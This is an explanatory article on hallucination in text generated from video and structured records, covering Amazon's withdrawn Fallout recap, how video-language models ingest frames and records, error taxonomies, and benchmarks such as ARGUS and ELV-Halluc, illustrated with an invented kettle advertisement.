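# Hallucination and factual error in text generated from video and structured data

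## How models write text from video and records

In language model research, a hallucination is a fluent statement that its source material contradicts or does not support. The problem is easiest to see when a text has a definite source: a video to caption, a television season to recap, or a structured record (facts stored in named fields, such as a product's attributes or a match's event log) to put into prose. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, found the same fault in summaries, dialogue, translation and descriptions of data, and noted that it is hard to catch at first glance because the text sounds natural.

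In November 2025, Amazon introduced Video Recaps on its streaming service Prime Video, short films that summarise the last season of a series for viewers about to start the next. In the recap of *Fallout*, a drama about the survivors of a nuclear war, the voiceover placed the flashbacks in the 1950s, although they take place in 2077, in a future that looks like the fifties. The recap also said that in the finale the heroine, Lucy, must die or leave with a character called the Ghoul, when he actually lets her choose between staying behind and joining him to look for her father. A viewer pointed out both errors online on 24 November, and GamesRadar+'s *The official Fallout season 1 recap is filled with AI* reported them on 11 December after checking the video. Amazon took the recap down that Friday, five days before the second season began, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled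 AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault*. Recaps of several other series seem to have been removed too, and TechRadar's *Prime Video hits pause on its AI-powered recaps* noted that Amazon had not said when or whether they would return.

Amazon had described the production process only in outline. Its software analyses a season's plot points and character arcs, picks clips, and joins them with dialogue, music and an AI-generated voiceover. Amazon did not say whether the software takes frames, subtitles, scripts or some mixture as input. It did say that the models behind X-Ray Recaps, an older, text-only feature, analyse video segments together with subtitles or dialogue. The company says that Video Recaps build on this feature, but not whether they take the same inputs. It did not explain the errors or reply to Gizmodo's request for comment. TheWrap blamed the retro-futuristic sets, which is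 a plausible guess.

According to a viewer's post in TV Insider's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered ‘Fallout’ Recap After Angering Fanbase*, the narrator first spoke of a "1950s-esque" America and later said the scenes were set in the 1950s. The first phrase is a fair description of how the scenes look, but the later date is wrong. The people who normally cut recaps would be unlikely to make that mistake. One of them, quoted in The Independent's *Amazon removes AI recap from Fallout after mistakes*, said that assistant editors usually do the job and know the show, whereas a model works from its input and what it absorbed in training.

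### From video to the language model

In an invented example, a shop wants an advertisement for an electric kettle. The shop has a 20-second clip in which a hand fills the kettle at a tap, presses the switch and, after a cut, pours steaming water into a mug. It also has a product record with five fields: name, Tarn; capacity, 1.7 litres; power, 2,200 watts; colour, matt black; warranty, two years.

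The clip would usually go to a video-language model, a language model that receives encoded video frames, and sometimes sound, together with a text prompt. Miranda Paredes, Saavedra and Pizarro (2026), in *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models*, compared eight such models at captioning television news. The components differ between models, but a model usually samples frames, encodes them, projects the result into the language model and generates text.

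A video holds far more frames than a model can take in, so the first step is to sample them. The kettle clip has 500 frames at 25 per second, and the number that reach the model varies considerably with the settings. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, gave the open model Qwen3-VL two frames per second and InternVL3.5 32 frames regardless of the video's length. It gave GPT-5 one frame per second, but reduced videos of 50 to 80 seconds to 50 frames. The kettle clip would yield 40, 32 and 20 frames under these settings, which cover it fairly well. In a ten-minute video, however, 32 frames would be about 19 seconds apart. As *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame." Some systems therefore sample more densely when the picture moves. *MOSS-VL Technical Report*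 (2026) describes training at 1 to 16 frames per second depending on motion, though the released software defaults to one per second and 256 frames. For Google's Gemini, *MEDit-Bench* uploaded the file and left the sampling to the service, so a customer who does the same may not know which frames a description is based on.

A still frame doesn't show when in the video it occurs. The model in *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) treats each sampled frame as a separate picture and receives a text timestamp just before it. MOSS-VL does much the same. Without timestamps or similar information, a language model would have to infer from the order of the pictures how long an event took.

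A visual encoder then turns each frame into numbers. It divides the picture into small squares, 16 by 16 pixels in MOSS-VL, and computes for each square a list of numbers, known as a feature, that summarises its content. Language models cannot use these lists directly, because they work on lists of another kind, which stand for pieces of text. A projector makes the conversion. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) the projector is a small two-layer neural network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a list of the same length as those the language model uses internally for text. Wu and colleagues write the whole route as

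$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$$

where $x_{1:T}$ are the frames, $E_v$ is the encoder, $P$ is the projector and $z_{1:L}$ are the $L$ tokens that arrive at the language model.

The size of $L$ matters for errors. With 16-pixel squares and two-by-two merging, a frame 448 pixels on each side yields 784 features and then 196 tokens, so twenty such frames yield 3,920 tokens. Those tokens share a limited context window (the amount of material a model can process at once) with the instructions and the text in progress. Miranda Paredes and colleagues had to work out by hand how many frames would fit for Gemma 3, one of their eight models. Heavier compression frees space, and LLaMA-VID, a design cited by Wu and colleagues, reduces a frame to as few as two tokens. Wu and colleagues warn that compression can also remove brief events and small objects. A litre scale printed on the side of the kettle would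 be one of the first details lost.

Some models encode the audio track separately from the frames, but work on short clips usually leaves it out. If a presenter in the kettle clip mentioned the boiling time, a model without audio input would not receive that fact unless somebody added a transcript to the prompt.

### From a record to the language model

A record needs no encoder because a program can write it out as a string of field names and values, a step called serialisation. The string then enters the prompt as ordinary text, such as "name: Tarn; capacity: 1.7 litres; power: 2,200 watts". In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) serialised only the highlighted cells of tables from ToTTo. This dataset pairs tables with descriptions and highlights the cells that each description should cover.

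Records have no equivalent of the missing video frame, provided the program writes out every relevant field. The main weakness is that the table's arrangement can be lost. A number in a basketball table gets its meaning from its row and column, so a string such as "18 5 108" is useless without the labels for wins, losses and points. The record and the clip also supply different facts. The record gives the kettle's exact capacity, which the model could at best guess from the clip, but only the clip shows the steam and the mug.

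### One word after another

Once the source is inside the language model, the two routes become one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a text token is a word or a piece of one), a selection rule picks one, the chosen token joins the text, and the computation starts again. *VideoLatent* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid V, Q) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, V, Q)$$

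Here $V$ is the set of visual tokens and $Q$ is the text of the prompt, which would include the serialised record. Each new token $y_t$ depends on $V$, $Q$ and $y_{<t}$, the tokens the model has written so far.

Suppose the kettle draft has reached "The Tarn holds". The record is in the prompt, and a competent model will put nearly all of its probability on "1.7". Now suppose that the draft has reached "The Tarn boils a full load in". Neither the clip nor the record gives a boiling time. The probabilities must still add up to one, so they settle on words that tend to follow such a phrase, like "under", "just" or "three". The source enters the formula as a condition on every word, but no term in it stands for whether the source supports the word. A model could of course avoid the trap by never starting that sentence, and whether it starts one is also a matter of probabilities, a few words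 earlier. (Why models so often do start it is a separate question, with answers in their training data among other places.)

Diffusion language models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using context on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Like ordinary models, they choose words by probability. When Merimi and colleagues compared the two types, the diffusion models also produced statements that the tables did not support.

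### How much the source settles

A sports results service can print "Rockets 108, Nuggets 96" from a template with four slots. Each slot takes its value from a named field and the program chooses no words itself, so the line is right if the fields are right and the slots point to the correct ones.

A request for 200 lively words about the kettle, by comparison, asks for far more text than the source can support. Nearly everything the source supports fits into two sentences: "The matt black Tarn kettle holds 1.7 litres, draws 2,200 watts and comes with a two-year warranty. In the clip, a hand fills it at the tap, presses the switch and pours steaming water into a mug." That is 37 words, so the model has to produce another 163. Such an output is loosely constrained, meaning that the source determines some of the words of a good text and leaves many others for the model to fill in.

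Words that the clip and the record don't determine need not be false. "Go on, put the kettle on" adds six such words without claiming anything about the product. But most stock advertising phrases make factual claims. A customer could hold the shop to "quick to boil", "whisper-quiet" or "easy to clean", and nothing in the clip or the record supports them. A higher word count or a more excited tone leaves more words to fill without adding any evidence.

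How much invention people tolerate depends on the task. Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance in summarising and in writing from data, and more in open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. Clients want advertisements and recaps to be as lively as conversation, but need them to be as accurate as a data report. Amazon, for example, advertised its recaps as "theatrical-quality". The writer of a recap may choose the scenes, their order and the adjectives, but must get facts such as the year right.

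### Names for what can go wrong

Checking text generated from video or records starts with breaking it into claims. Ji and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that the Houston Rockets (18-4) beat the Denver Nuggets (10-13) by 108 to 96. It makes at least four claims: who won, the score, and each team's record for the season. The source table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for Houston, so the claim about Houston's record is wrong and the other three are right. Judging the sentence only as a whole would hide that difference.

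| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The smallest piece of a text that someone can judge true or false by itself | "A black kettle that holds 1.7 litres" makes two claims, one about colour and one about capacity |
| Faithfulness | Agreement with the source | "Holds 1.7 litres" matches the record |
| Factuality | Agreement with the world | "Holds 1.7 litres" matches what a measuring jug shows |
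| Contradiction | A claim that conflicts with the source | "Holds two litres" |
| Unsupported addition | A claim that the source neither confirms nor denies | "Boils in three minutes" |
| Omission | Something important in the source that the text leaves out | The advertisement never gives the capacity |

A hallucination either contradicts the source or adds something the source doesn't support. Researchers call the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic, but they don't always use the word "hallucination" consistently. *Distorted or Fabricated* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination in video models as plausible output that contradicts what the video shows, yet its classification also covers claims for which the video offers no clear evidence, such as a report of cooking based only on seeing a kitchen. Two error counts may therefore not be comparable if only one includes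 unsupported additions.

Faithfulness and factuality can differ in either direction. Suppose the Tarn switches itself off when the water boils, but neither the record nor the clip shows it. "Switches off automatically" is then true but unfaithful, because the source doesn't support it. Ji and colleagues grant that such additions can make a text more informative, but report that most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. That caution seems right for a shop, which can't tell the correct additions from the incorrect ones without checking the kettle itself. In the opposite case, if someone typed 1.7 into the record for a kettle that holds 1.5 litres, an advertisement promising 1.7 litres is faithful but false, and improving the writing model won't correct it.

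Omission is a different kind of fault because there is no false or unsupported claim to point to. A product description that says only "This is a kettle" contains no hallucination, but it leaves out what a buyer needs to know. A measure that counts only false or unsupported claims will give such a text a good score. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that the error categories in their manual evaluation do not directly capture omissions.

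The *Fallout* recap shows that these labels depend on what counts as the source. The phrase "in the 1950s" contradicts the season itself. If the source is the material that Amazon's software received, the phrase could be a contradiction or an unsupported addition, depending on whether that material gave the year. Viewers objected to the line about the finale mainly because it implied that the Ghoul would kill Lucy if she refused. A checker who compares only the literal words with the scene could miss that implication.

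## Deciding which statements the source supports

Counting the errors in a text requires a written definition of an error, and even careful readers disagree about what qualifies. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had seven members of their team mark the errors in the same twelve texts, which language models had written from structured data such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. Although the annotators followed the team's own guidelines, their agreement averaged 0.444 on a scale where 1 means that two people marked the same words and gave them the same labels.

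Written rules still help. The team also used language models as annotators and compared their marks with human ones. Without the detailed guidelines, agreement fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, and both models marked more errors per text. Agreement was low even with the guidelines, and newer models may need less guidance.

The shop from the last section has a second kettle to sell, and a draft advertisement for it will serve to try out each rule. In a 24-second clip, someone fills a steel-coloured kettle at the tap, sets it on the worktop and switches it on. After a cut, the person pours hot water into a mug while the camera zooms out. The record has three fields: capacity, 1.7 litres; power, 2,200 W; colour, "steel". A model has written this:

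> This handsome stainless steel kettle holds 1.7 litres. You fill it, press the switch and pour, and with 2,200 watts it boils in under three minutes. It's dishwasher safe and loved by families.

### Sentences or single claims

The draft's opening sentence describes appearance, material and capacity, so judging it as a whole would hide the correct parts, as with the basketball sentence in the last section.

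Some researchers prefer to judge larger units of text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, asked annotators for one yes-or-no verdict on an entire output, reasoning that a single unsupported part makes the whole unsupported. This keeps the annotators' task simple. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025), in *HalDec-Bench*, judged image captions sentence by sentence because annotators disagree more about which words are wrong than about whether a sentence contains a mistake. By contrast, the annotators in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) marked the smallest faulty span, down to a single word.

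The choice can change the error rate enormously. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, a test of video captioning, report one rate per caption and another per event:

$$\text{CHR} = \frac{|C^{\text{hallu}}|}{|C|} \qquad \text{EHR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{|E_c^{\text{hallu}}|}{|E_c^{\text{total}}|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of captions, $C^{\text{hallu}}$ is the set of captions with at least one hallucinated event, and $E_c$ is the set of events described in caption $c$. Suppose each of ten captions describes five events, one of them invented. The caption rate is then 100% and the event rate 20%. For the shop, single claims are the better unit, since an editor needs to know which words to cut. The rate per draft is also useful, because a customer reads the whole advertisement.

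When a text is split into claims, a fragment can lose its meaning. "It boils in under three minutes" needs a subject, and arguably an amount of water, before anyone can judge it. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators read each output without the source and say whether they understood all of it, and only then showed them the source. When annotators could see the source from the start, they tended to be forgiving and to fill in missing context from it.

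### When the source is silent

Neither the clip nor the record mentions dishwashers, so "dishwasher safe" is an error only if the rulebook counts unsupported additions.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, set out the possibilities precisely. Let $D$ be the source, $E$ knowledge of the outside world and $s$ the statement under judgement, and let $\vDash$ mean "logically implies". A statement that the source doesn't imply falls into one of these classes:

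- contradicting, if $D \vDash \neg s$;
- dependent on outside knowledge, if $D \nvDash s$ but $D \cup E \vDash s$;
- fabricated, if the source neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge doesn't support it either.

They applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from several language models' summaries of text documents. About 12% of the sentences were fabricated, about 3% contradicted the document, and another 9% depended on outside knowledge. The error rate is therefore about 3% if only contradictions count as errors, 15% if fabrications count too, and 24% if sentences that depend on outside knowledge are also included.

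The gap was even wider for GPT-5. Unfaithful sentences made up 6% of the total, and another 16% either needed outside knowledge or could be read in ways that led to different verdicts. A buyer comparing that 6% with another laboratory's 22% might be looking at the same behaviour, since a laboratory that counted both groups as unfaithful would report 22%.

The argument for leniency is that every source is incomplete. The record has no field for whether the kettle heats water, and flagging a statement that it does would waste an editor's time. But an unsupported claim about a feature that a buyer might pay for should count as an error until somebody adds the feature to the record.

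*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) treats an omission as a contradiction only if the text claims to be complete. An advertisement may leave out the mug in the clip, but "there is nothing on the worktop except the kettle" would be wrong if the mug was there too.

### Inference and background knowledge

Few useful texts repeat their source word for word, so some inference has to be allowed. Rashkin and colleagues suggest testing a statement by putting "according to the source" in front of it and asking whether the result is true. They tell annotators to apply the test strictly, without adding assumptions.

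Some cases are still awkward. In one of their examples, a source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a text states that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the statement, a checker must also know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions, which the source specifies only for the first.

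Ding and colleagues found a case in which whether a statement seems supported depends entirely on what the reader knows. A news story said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will see a paraphrase, while others will see an unsupported claim. The annotators could put such a sentence in the outside-knowledge class only if they cited a reliable web page for the missing fact. This rule is worth copying because colleagues can check the page instead of arguing about what everybody knows.

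Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of language as part of reading the source, so nobody has to cite a page to show that "W" stands for watts. When a sentence has more than one reading, they keep every plausible label instead of making annotators guess which reading the writer meant.

The draft's "stainless steel" is harder to justify than it looks, because the record lists steel as a colour and doesn't give the material, and painted plastic can look like brushed metal on film. Chen and colleagues include material among the properties that a checker may judge from a video, which may be enough for a caption. In an advertisement, though, the shop would be promising the customer a particular material, so it should want a material field in the record first.

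### Mood, motive and praise

Captions often attribute feelings and motives to the people shown. A model might write that a person is making tea to unwind after a long day, but a 24-second clip of pouring can't establish that. Chen and colleagues leave claims about intention, cause and atmosphere out of their benchmark. Saito and colleagues let annotators label a sentence "unknown" if it describes something a picture can't confirm or rule out, such as a smell or the wind, and exclude those sentences from the scoring.

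Both exclusions make sense in a benchmark, which needs items with a clear right answer. They would work poorly for advertising copy, which is full of the language they exclude. A draft could include an invented happy family, stressful morning and grateful guest and still get a perfect score.

A more useful test is whether any evidence could show the phrase to be wrong. No evidence could refute "handsome", so an editor can treat it as opinion. "Loved by families" sounds similar, but it is a claim about real buyers that reviews or a survey could refute. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its instructions for a language model judge include an example that marks "popular" as a "not checkable" error because the data do not mention popularity. A motive is also a claim about a person, and should count as unsupported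 unless the source gives it.

### Eight types of error in video

An editor who sees a label such as "contradiction" knows that something is wrong, but not what kind of error the system makes, so a rulebook also needs error types. VidHalLoc, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, has eight. It is meant for testing detectors, and the specialised ones did badly on it, but people can use its list of error types equally well.

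| Type | What the text gets wrong | Example for the kettle clip |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether a thing or scene is there at all | "A toaster stands by the kettle", when there is no toaster |
| Category | What kind of thing it is | Calling the kettle a coffee pot |
| Quantity | How many there are | "Two mugs", when there is one |
| Attribute | A visible property | "A red kettle" |
| Spatial relation | Where things are relative to each other | "The kettle stands on the hob", when it is on the worktop |
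| Action | What someone or something does | "She empties the kettle at the tap", when she fills it |
| Temporal order | Which of two real events came first | "She switches it on, then fills it" |
| Camera movement | What the camera or the editing does | "The camera zooms in as she pours", when it zooms out |

Each wrong fact is labeled separately with exactly one error type, so the types need rules to distinguish them. Calling a cat a dog is a category error, whereas reporting a dog where there is no animal is an existence error. Describing an open door as closed is an attribute error, but "he closes the door" is an action error if he opens it. Reporting two events in the wrong order is an order error only if both happened. Some mistakes fit none of these types, such as attributing an action to the wrong person.

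Two workers labelled 800 of the benchmark's items and chose the same type 97% of the time. Their agreement was far higher than that of Kasner and colleagues' annotators, who had to find the errors in running text. The workers' task was much easier because they compared ready-made pairs of statements that differed in one detail.

Other lists classify errors differently. Saito and colleagues count wrong actions as attribute errors and have separate types for misread text and for the direction an object faces. Chen and colleagues count errors about on-screen text as attribute errors and give actions their own type. The "attribute errors" in the two lists are therefore not comparable.

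None of the eight types fits "dishwasher safe" or "loved by families", because no frame of the clip could show whether either claim is true. For text that also draws on a record, Kasner and colleagues use types that partly cover such claims: contradictory, not checkable, and misleading. They define a misleading statement as one that is technically true but distorts or leaves out important information.

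### How serious an error is

The annotators in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* gave every error a type, a reason and a severity level. Ding and colleagues built severity into their classes by ranking a contradiction as worse than a fabrication.

That ranking doesn't suit a shop. If the draft called the kettle silver-grey instead of steel, few customers would mind, even if a strict checker called it a contradiction. "Dishwasher safe" is only an unsupported addition, but it could lead a customer to ruin the kettle. Severity should depend on what happens to someone who relies on the claim. It is best recorded in its own column, with the count left unweighted, because the next team will choose different weights.

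### The kettle draft, labelled

Most of the draft's claims are now easy to label. "Boils in under three minutes" takes some arithmetic. The clip can't settle it, because the cut hides the wait. Heating water takes at least

$$t = \frac{m\,c\,\Delta T}{P}$$

seconds, where $m$ is the mass of the water in kilograms, $c$ is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree (about 4,186 joules), $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature and $P$ is the power in watts. For a full kettle going from 20 to 100 °C, this gives

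$$t = \frac{1.7 \times 4{,}186 \times 80}{2{,}200} \approx 259 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 4 minutes 19 seconds. One litre takes about 2 minutes 32 seconds.

These are minimum times, since a real kettle also heats its own body and the air around it. The calculation therefore rules out the claim for a full kettle but doesn't quite confirm it for a litre. To boil a litre in three minutes, the kettle would have to put about 85% of its electricity into the water, which is plausible, but the record doesn't give the kettle's efficiency.

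So the verdict depends on whether the rules let checkers calculate and on how they tell checkers to read "boils". If checkers may not calculate, the claim is an unsupported addition under either reading. If they may, the claim is a contradiction when "boils" refers to a full kettle, and open or acceptable when it refers to a litre. The draft gives the capacity one sentence earlier, so a customer will probably think of 1.7 litres. Even under the one-litre reading, the claim could fairly be labelled "misleading". Rashkin and colleagues likewise count a statement as not fully supported if it lacks important context.

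The table uses two sets of rules. Under the strict rules, the clip or the record must support every description, including praise, and checkers take performance claims to refer to a full kettle. Under the lenient rules, praise needs no support, checkers may use background knowledge, and they give unclear claims the most favourable reading.

| Claim | Evidence in clip or record | Strict | Lenient |
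|---|---|---|---|
| Handsome | None | Unsupported addition | Not judged |
| Stainless steel | Colour "steel"; looks like steel | Unsupported addition | Supported |
| Holds 1.7 litres | Capacity field | Supported | Supported |
| You fill it, press the switch and pour | Clip | Supported | Supported |
| 2,200 watts | Power field | Supported | Supported |
| Boils in under three minutes | No time given; calculation from power and capacity | Contradiction | Supported |
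| Dishwasher safe | None | Unsupported addition | Unsupported addition |
| Loved by families | None | Unsupported addition | Not judged |

Under the strict rulebook, five of the eight claims are errors, a rate of 63%. Under the lenient one, the rate is one in six, or 17%, partly because exempting praise also reduces the number of claims. Background knowledge counts against "dishwasher safe", since electric kettles generally shouldn't go under water. The strict rate is 100% and the lenient rate 33% when counted by sentence, and both are 100% when counted by draft.

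The sensible rulebook for the shop is close to the strict one but exempts "handsome" as opinion. That leaves four errors in seven claims, or 57%. An editor could keep "stainless steel" after checking the material and adding it to the record, and could replace the boiling claim with a measured time for a stated amount of water.

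## Measuring errors in descriptions of video

A team can use a rulebook like the shop's to judge a single draft, but to compare models it has to apply the rules to a few hundred videos. The most direct way is to have people watch each video and mark the errors in its caption. Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, had three graduate students do this for 200 videos of everyday activities and 100 cooking videos. Each collection had captions from five systems. They counted contradictions and unsupported additions as errors and ignored omissions.

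Across the same texts, the students found errors in 15.2% of the words, 57.0% of the sentences and 87.8% of the captions. Wrong actions were the most common error in the everyday videos, at 38%, while wrong objects made up 93% of the errors in the cooking videos. These rates are out of date because the systems were specialised captioning networks, not general video-language models like today's.

Marking by hand is slow and must be repeated for every new model. An older, faster method is to count the word sequences that a caption shares with a reference text, as the BLEU-4 score does. On the everyday videos, Liu and Wan found a correlation of only 0.17 between BLEU-4 and the share of correct sentences. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on recent models' captions, which people had already accepted or rejected. It separated the two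 groups about as well as chance.

### How ARGUS scores a caption

*ARGUS*, a benchmark that Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, uses a language model to grade video descriptions. It contains 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, each with a detailed human caption averaging 477 words. The model under test usually receives 16 frames and is asked to describe the video in great detail. GPT-4o then compares the model's caption with the human one, sentence by sentence, without seeing the video.

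The judge first classifies each sentence as a summary, visual description or action. It then labels the sentence entailed if the human caption supports it, contradicted if the caption conflicts with it, or undetermined if the caption does neither.

Each contradicted or undetermined sentence adds 1 to the penalty. Entailed sentences add nothing, except that each pair of entailed actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. To find the order, a program matches the model's sentences to the human ones in whichever way gives the lowest total penalty. Otherwise, one bad match to a distant sentence could make several correct actions look out of order.

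Rawal and colleagues divide this total by what they take to be the worst possible total for the caption:

$$\text{hallucination cost} = 100 \times \frac{\text{lowest total cost}}{(n-d) + 0.1 \times \frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the model's caption and $d$ is the number of entailed actions. The denominator is calculated as if every sentence failed except those describing the entailed actions, which appeared in reverse order.

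Suppose a model describes the clip of the steel-coloured kettle in ten sentences. Four are not entailed, such as one about a toaster. Two correctly describe the kettle and the worktop. The last four report real actions: filling the kettle, setting it down, switching it on and pouring. The caption puts the switching on before the setting down, so one pair is reversed. The cost is

$$100 \times \frac{4 + 0.1}{(10-4) + 0.1 \times 6} = 100 \times \frac{4.1}{6.6} \approx 62\%,$$

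although only 40% of the sentences fail. The reversed pair accounts for less than two points of the difference. Most of it comes from the denominator, which leaves out the four correct actions and adds back only 0.6 for their order.

With the same number of failed sentences, a model gets a worse score for reporting what happens than for reporting what things look like, which is strange for a test of video description. The cost would have been 4 / 10, or 40%, if all six correct sentences had been summaries or visual descriptions, but 4 / 5.5, or 73%, if all six had been actions in the right order.

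### What the ARGUS results mean

Of the 23 models that Rawal and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%. In a caption of ordinary length, the cost is at least the share of failed sentences and is usually higher, as in the kettle example. The figure is therefore not a share of false sentences, although they describe it as up to 40% hallucinated content.

A sentence marked as an error may still be true. About two thirds of the errors were undetermined, and even a 477-word human caption leaves out much of what a video shows. If a model correctly mentions a flower in the background that the caption omits, the judge may count the flower as a hallucination.

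In a check described in the appendix to *ARGUS*, 26 graduate students watched clips and said whether they agreed with each of the judge's verdicts. On average, they agreed with 91% of the verdicts in a clip. Most of the disagreement concerned visual details that the judge had rejected but the students could see in the video. The judge wrongly rejected about 8% of all lines. If it rejected 40% of lines, a fifth of its rejections would be mistakes. The students saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which probably raised the agreement.

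The error scores are still useful for comparing models tested in the same way. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about 44%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 48% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 58%. The worst model, the 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL2, scored 80%. Four other language models, used as judges in place of GPT-4o, ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92. This supports the ranking, but judges can produce the same ranking while counting different numbers of sentences as wrong.

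To measure omissions, Rawal and colleagues swap the two captions and check whether the model's text supports each human sentence. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an omission cost of about 60%. This is partly a product of the test, because the models' captions were on average about half as long as the human ones. A version of the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained on preferred and rejected answers had a hallucination cost of 45%, against 59% for the ordinary version, but its omission cost was 85%. It seems to have avoided errors partly by leaving things out. Across all the models, though, the two costs tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.65).

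Giving models more frames reduced omissions more reliably than hallucinations. When Rawal and colleagues raised the number of frames from 2 to 64 on 50 of the videos, omissions fell for all five models in this test. The hallucination cost improved by about 10% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but for Qwen2.5-VL it improved at first and got worse again at 64 frames. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family. The exception was InternVL2, which got worse between 1 and 4 billion parameters and recovered at 8 billion.

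The choice of videos can affect a model's score more than rewording the prompt or generating the captions again, which produced standard errors of only about 3 points. Qwen2.5-VL scored below 50% on the full ARGUS set but 62% on a random sample of 50 clips, and MiniCPM-V-2.6 went from below 50% to 69%. The full set seems to give steadier results, since *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports a score of 51% for Qwen2.5-VL in a rerun of ARGUS. A team's result on 50 of its own clips is therefore not comparable with a published average.

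### Answering questions and writing freely

Many benchmarks avoid needing a judge by asking questions with fixed answers, such as whether a clip contains one chameleon. The answers are easy to score, but the scores are a poor guide to how accurate the same model's free-form descriptions are.

Rawal and colleagues show this with a clip of a single chameleon that turns from red to pink to green. LLaVA-OneVision answered correctly when asked how many chameleons there were, but it described the scene as changing to "another red chameleon" and later to a green one.

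Answering a question about a video is easier than describing the video freely. The person who wrote the question has already chosen the fact to check and narrowed the answer to two options. A model that writes freely has to choose the facts itself and connect what it sees at different moments. It also builds on its own text, so once it mentions "another animal", a second animal is part of the context for every later sentence. Captions also make many claims that question writers didn't think to test.

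Some questions can be answered without the video. When Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text of paired questions from an older benchmark, VideoHallucer, it answered both correctly in 32.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. In one category it reached 61%.

They also tested the link between the two abilities directly. For 50 videos, they turned each sentence of a model's caption into a true-or-false question and put it to the same model. Accuracy on these questions had a correlation of −0.48 with the hallucination cost. Models that were better at checking sentences tended to hallucinate less in their captions, but the correlation is too weak for one score to replace the other.

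The ranking of models can also depend on whether they answer questions or write descriptions. *No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of generated videos with nearly the same background but different actions or objects. On yes-or-no questions, with credit only for consistently correct answers, Qwen2.5-VL scored 42% and GPT-4o 27%. On open descriptions, GPT-4o scored 48% and Qwen2.5-VL 45%. GPT-4o also judged the descriptions, so its small lead may not be real, but Qwen2.5-VL's large lead on the questions did not appear in the descriptions.

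A correct answer to a question about a video may not be based on the video. Gong and colleagues used a diagnostic tool to check the answers of three video systems against sampled frames. Between 42% and 65% of the correct answers lacked enough visual support.

### Long videos

The ARGUS videos are short, but a match lasts 90 minutes and a television season many hours. Long videos allow an error that is harder to spot, in which the text attaches a real detail from the video to the wrong event. For example, a recap could attribute one character's line to another.

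*ELV-Halluc*, which Lu, Wang and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tests for this error. It covers 200 videos made up of separate events, such as the items in a news programme. Each test gives a model three versions of a caption for one event, and the model has to classify each version as entirely correct or not. In one example, a news presenter reports on measles in front of a picture of a vaccine box. One false version replaces the box with American and Ukrainian flags, which appear elsewhere in the programme. Another replaces it with a COVID-19 test, which doesn't appear at all.

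A model earns credit only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one. Let $A_{\text{in}}$ be its accuracy when the false detail comes from the same video and $A_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy when the detail comes from outside. The benchmark then computes

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}}}{1 - A_{\text{in}}}.$$

If accuracy is 60% for outside details and 50% for details from the same video, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. A higher ratio means the model has particular trouble keeping events apart. In the benchmark's own analysis, the ratio was closely related to how well models locate events in time, but hardly related to their scores on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding. A good general score is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep events apart in a recap.

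The ratio is easy to misread because a model that answers "yes" to everything has an accuracy of zero on both kinds of pair, and so a ratio of zero, which looks perfect. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5% for EVA, a system that chooses which parts of a video to look at, against 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also reports that EVA had the highest overall accuracy in the comparison. Gong and colleagues measured a ratio of −0.5% for EVA, but an accuracy of only 0.6%. They suspect that the benchmark doesn't suit systems of this kind. The ratio isn't a sound basis for choosing such a system until somebody explains the conflict.

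ELV-Halluc also shares a limitation with all question-based tests. It measures whether a model can recognise a mix-up in somebody else's caption, but not how often the model would produce one in its own recap.

### Captions from 2026 models

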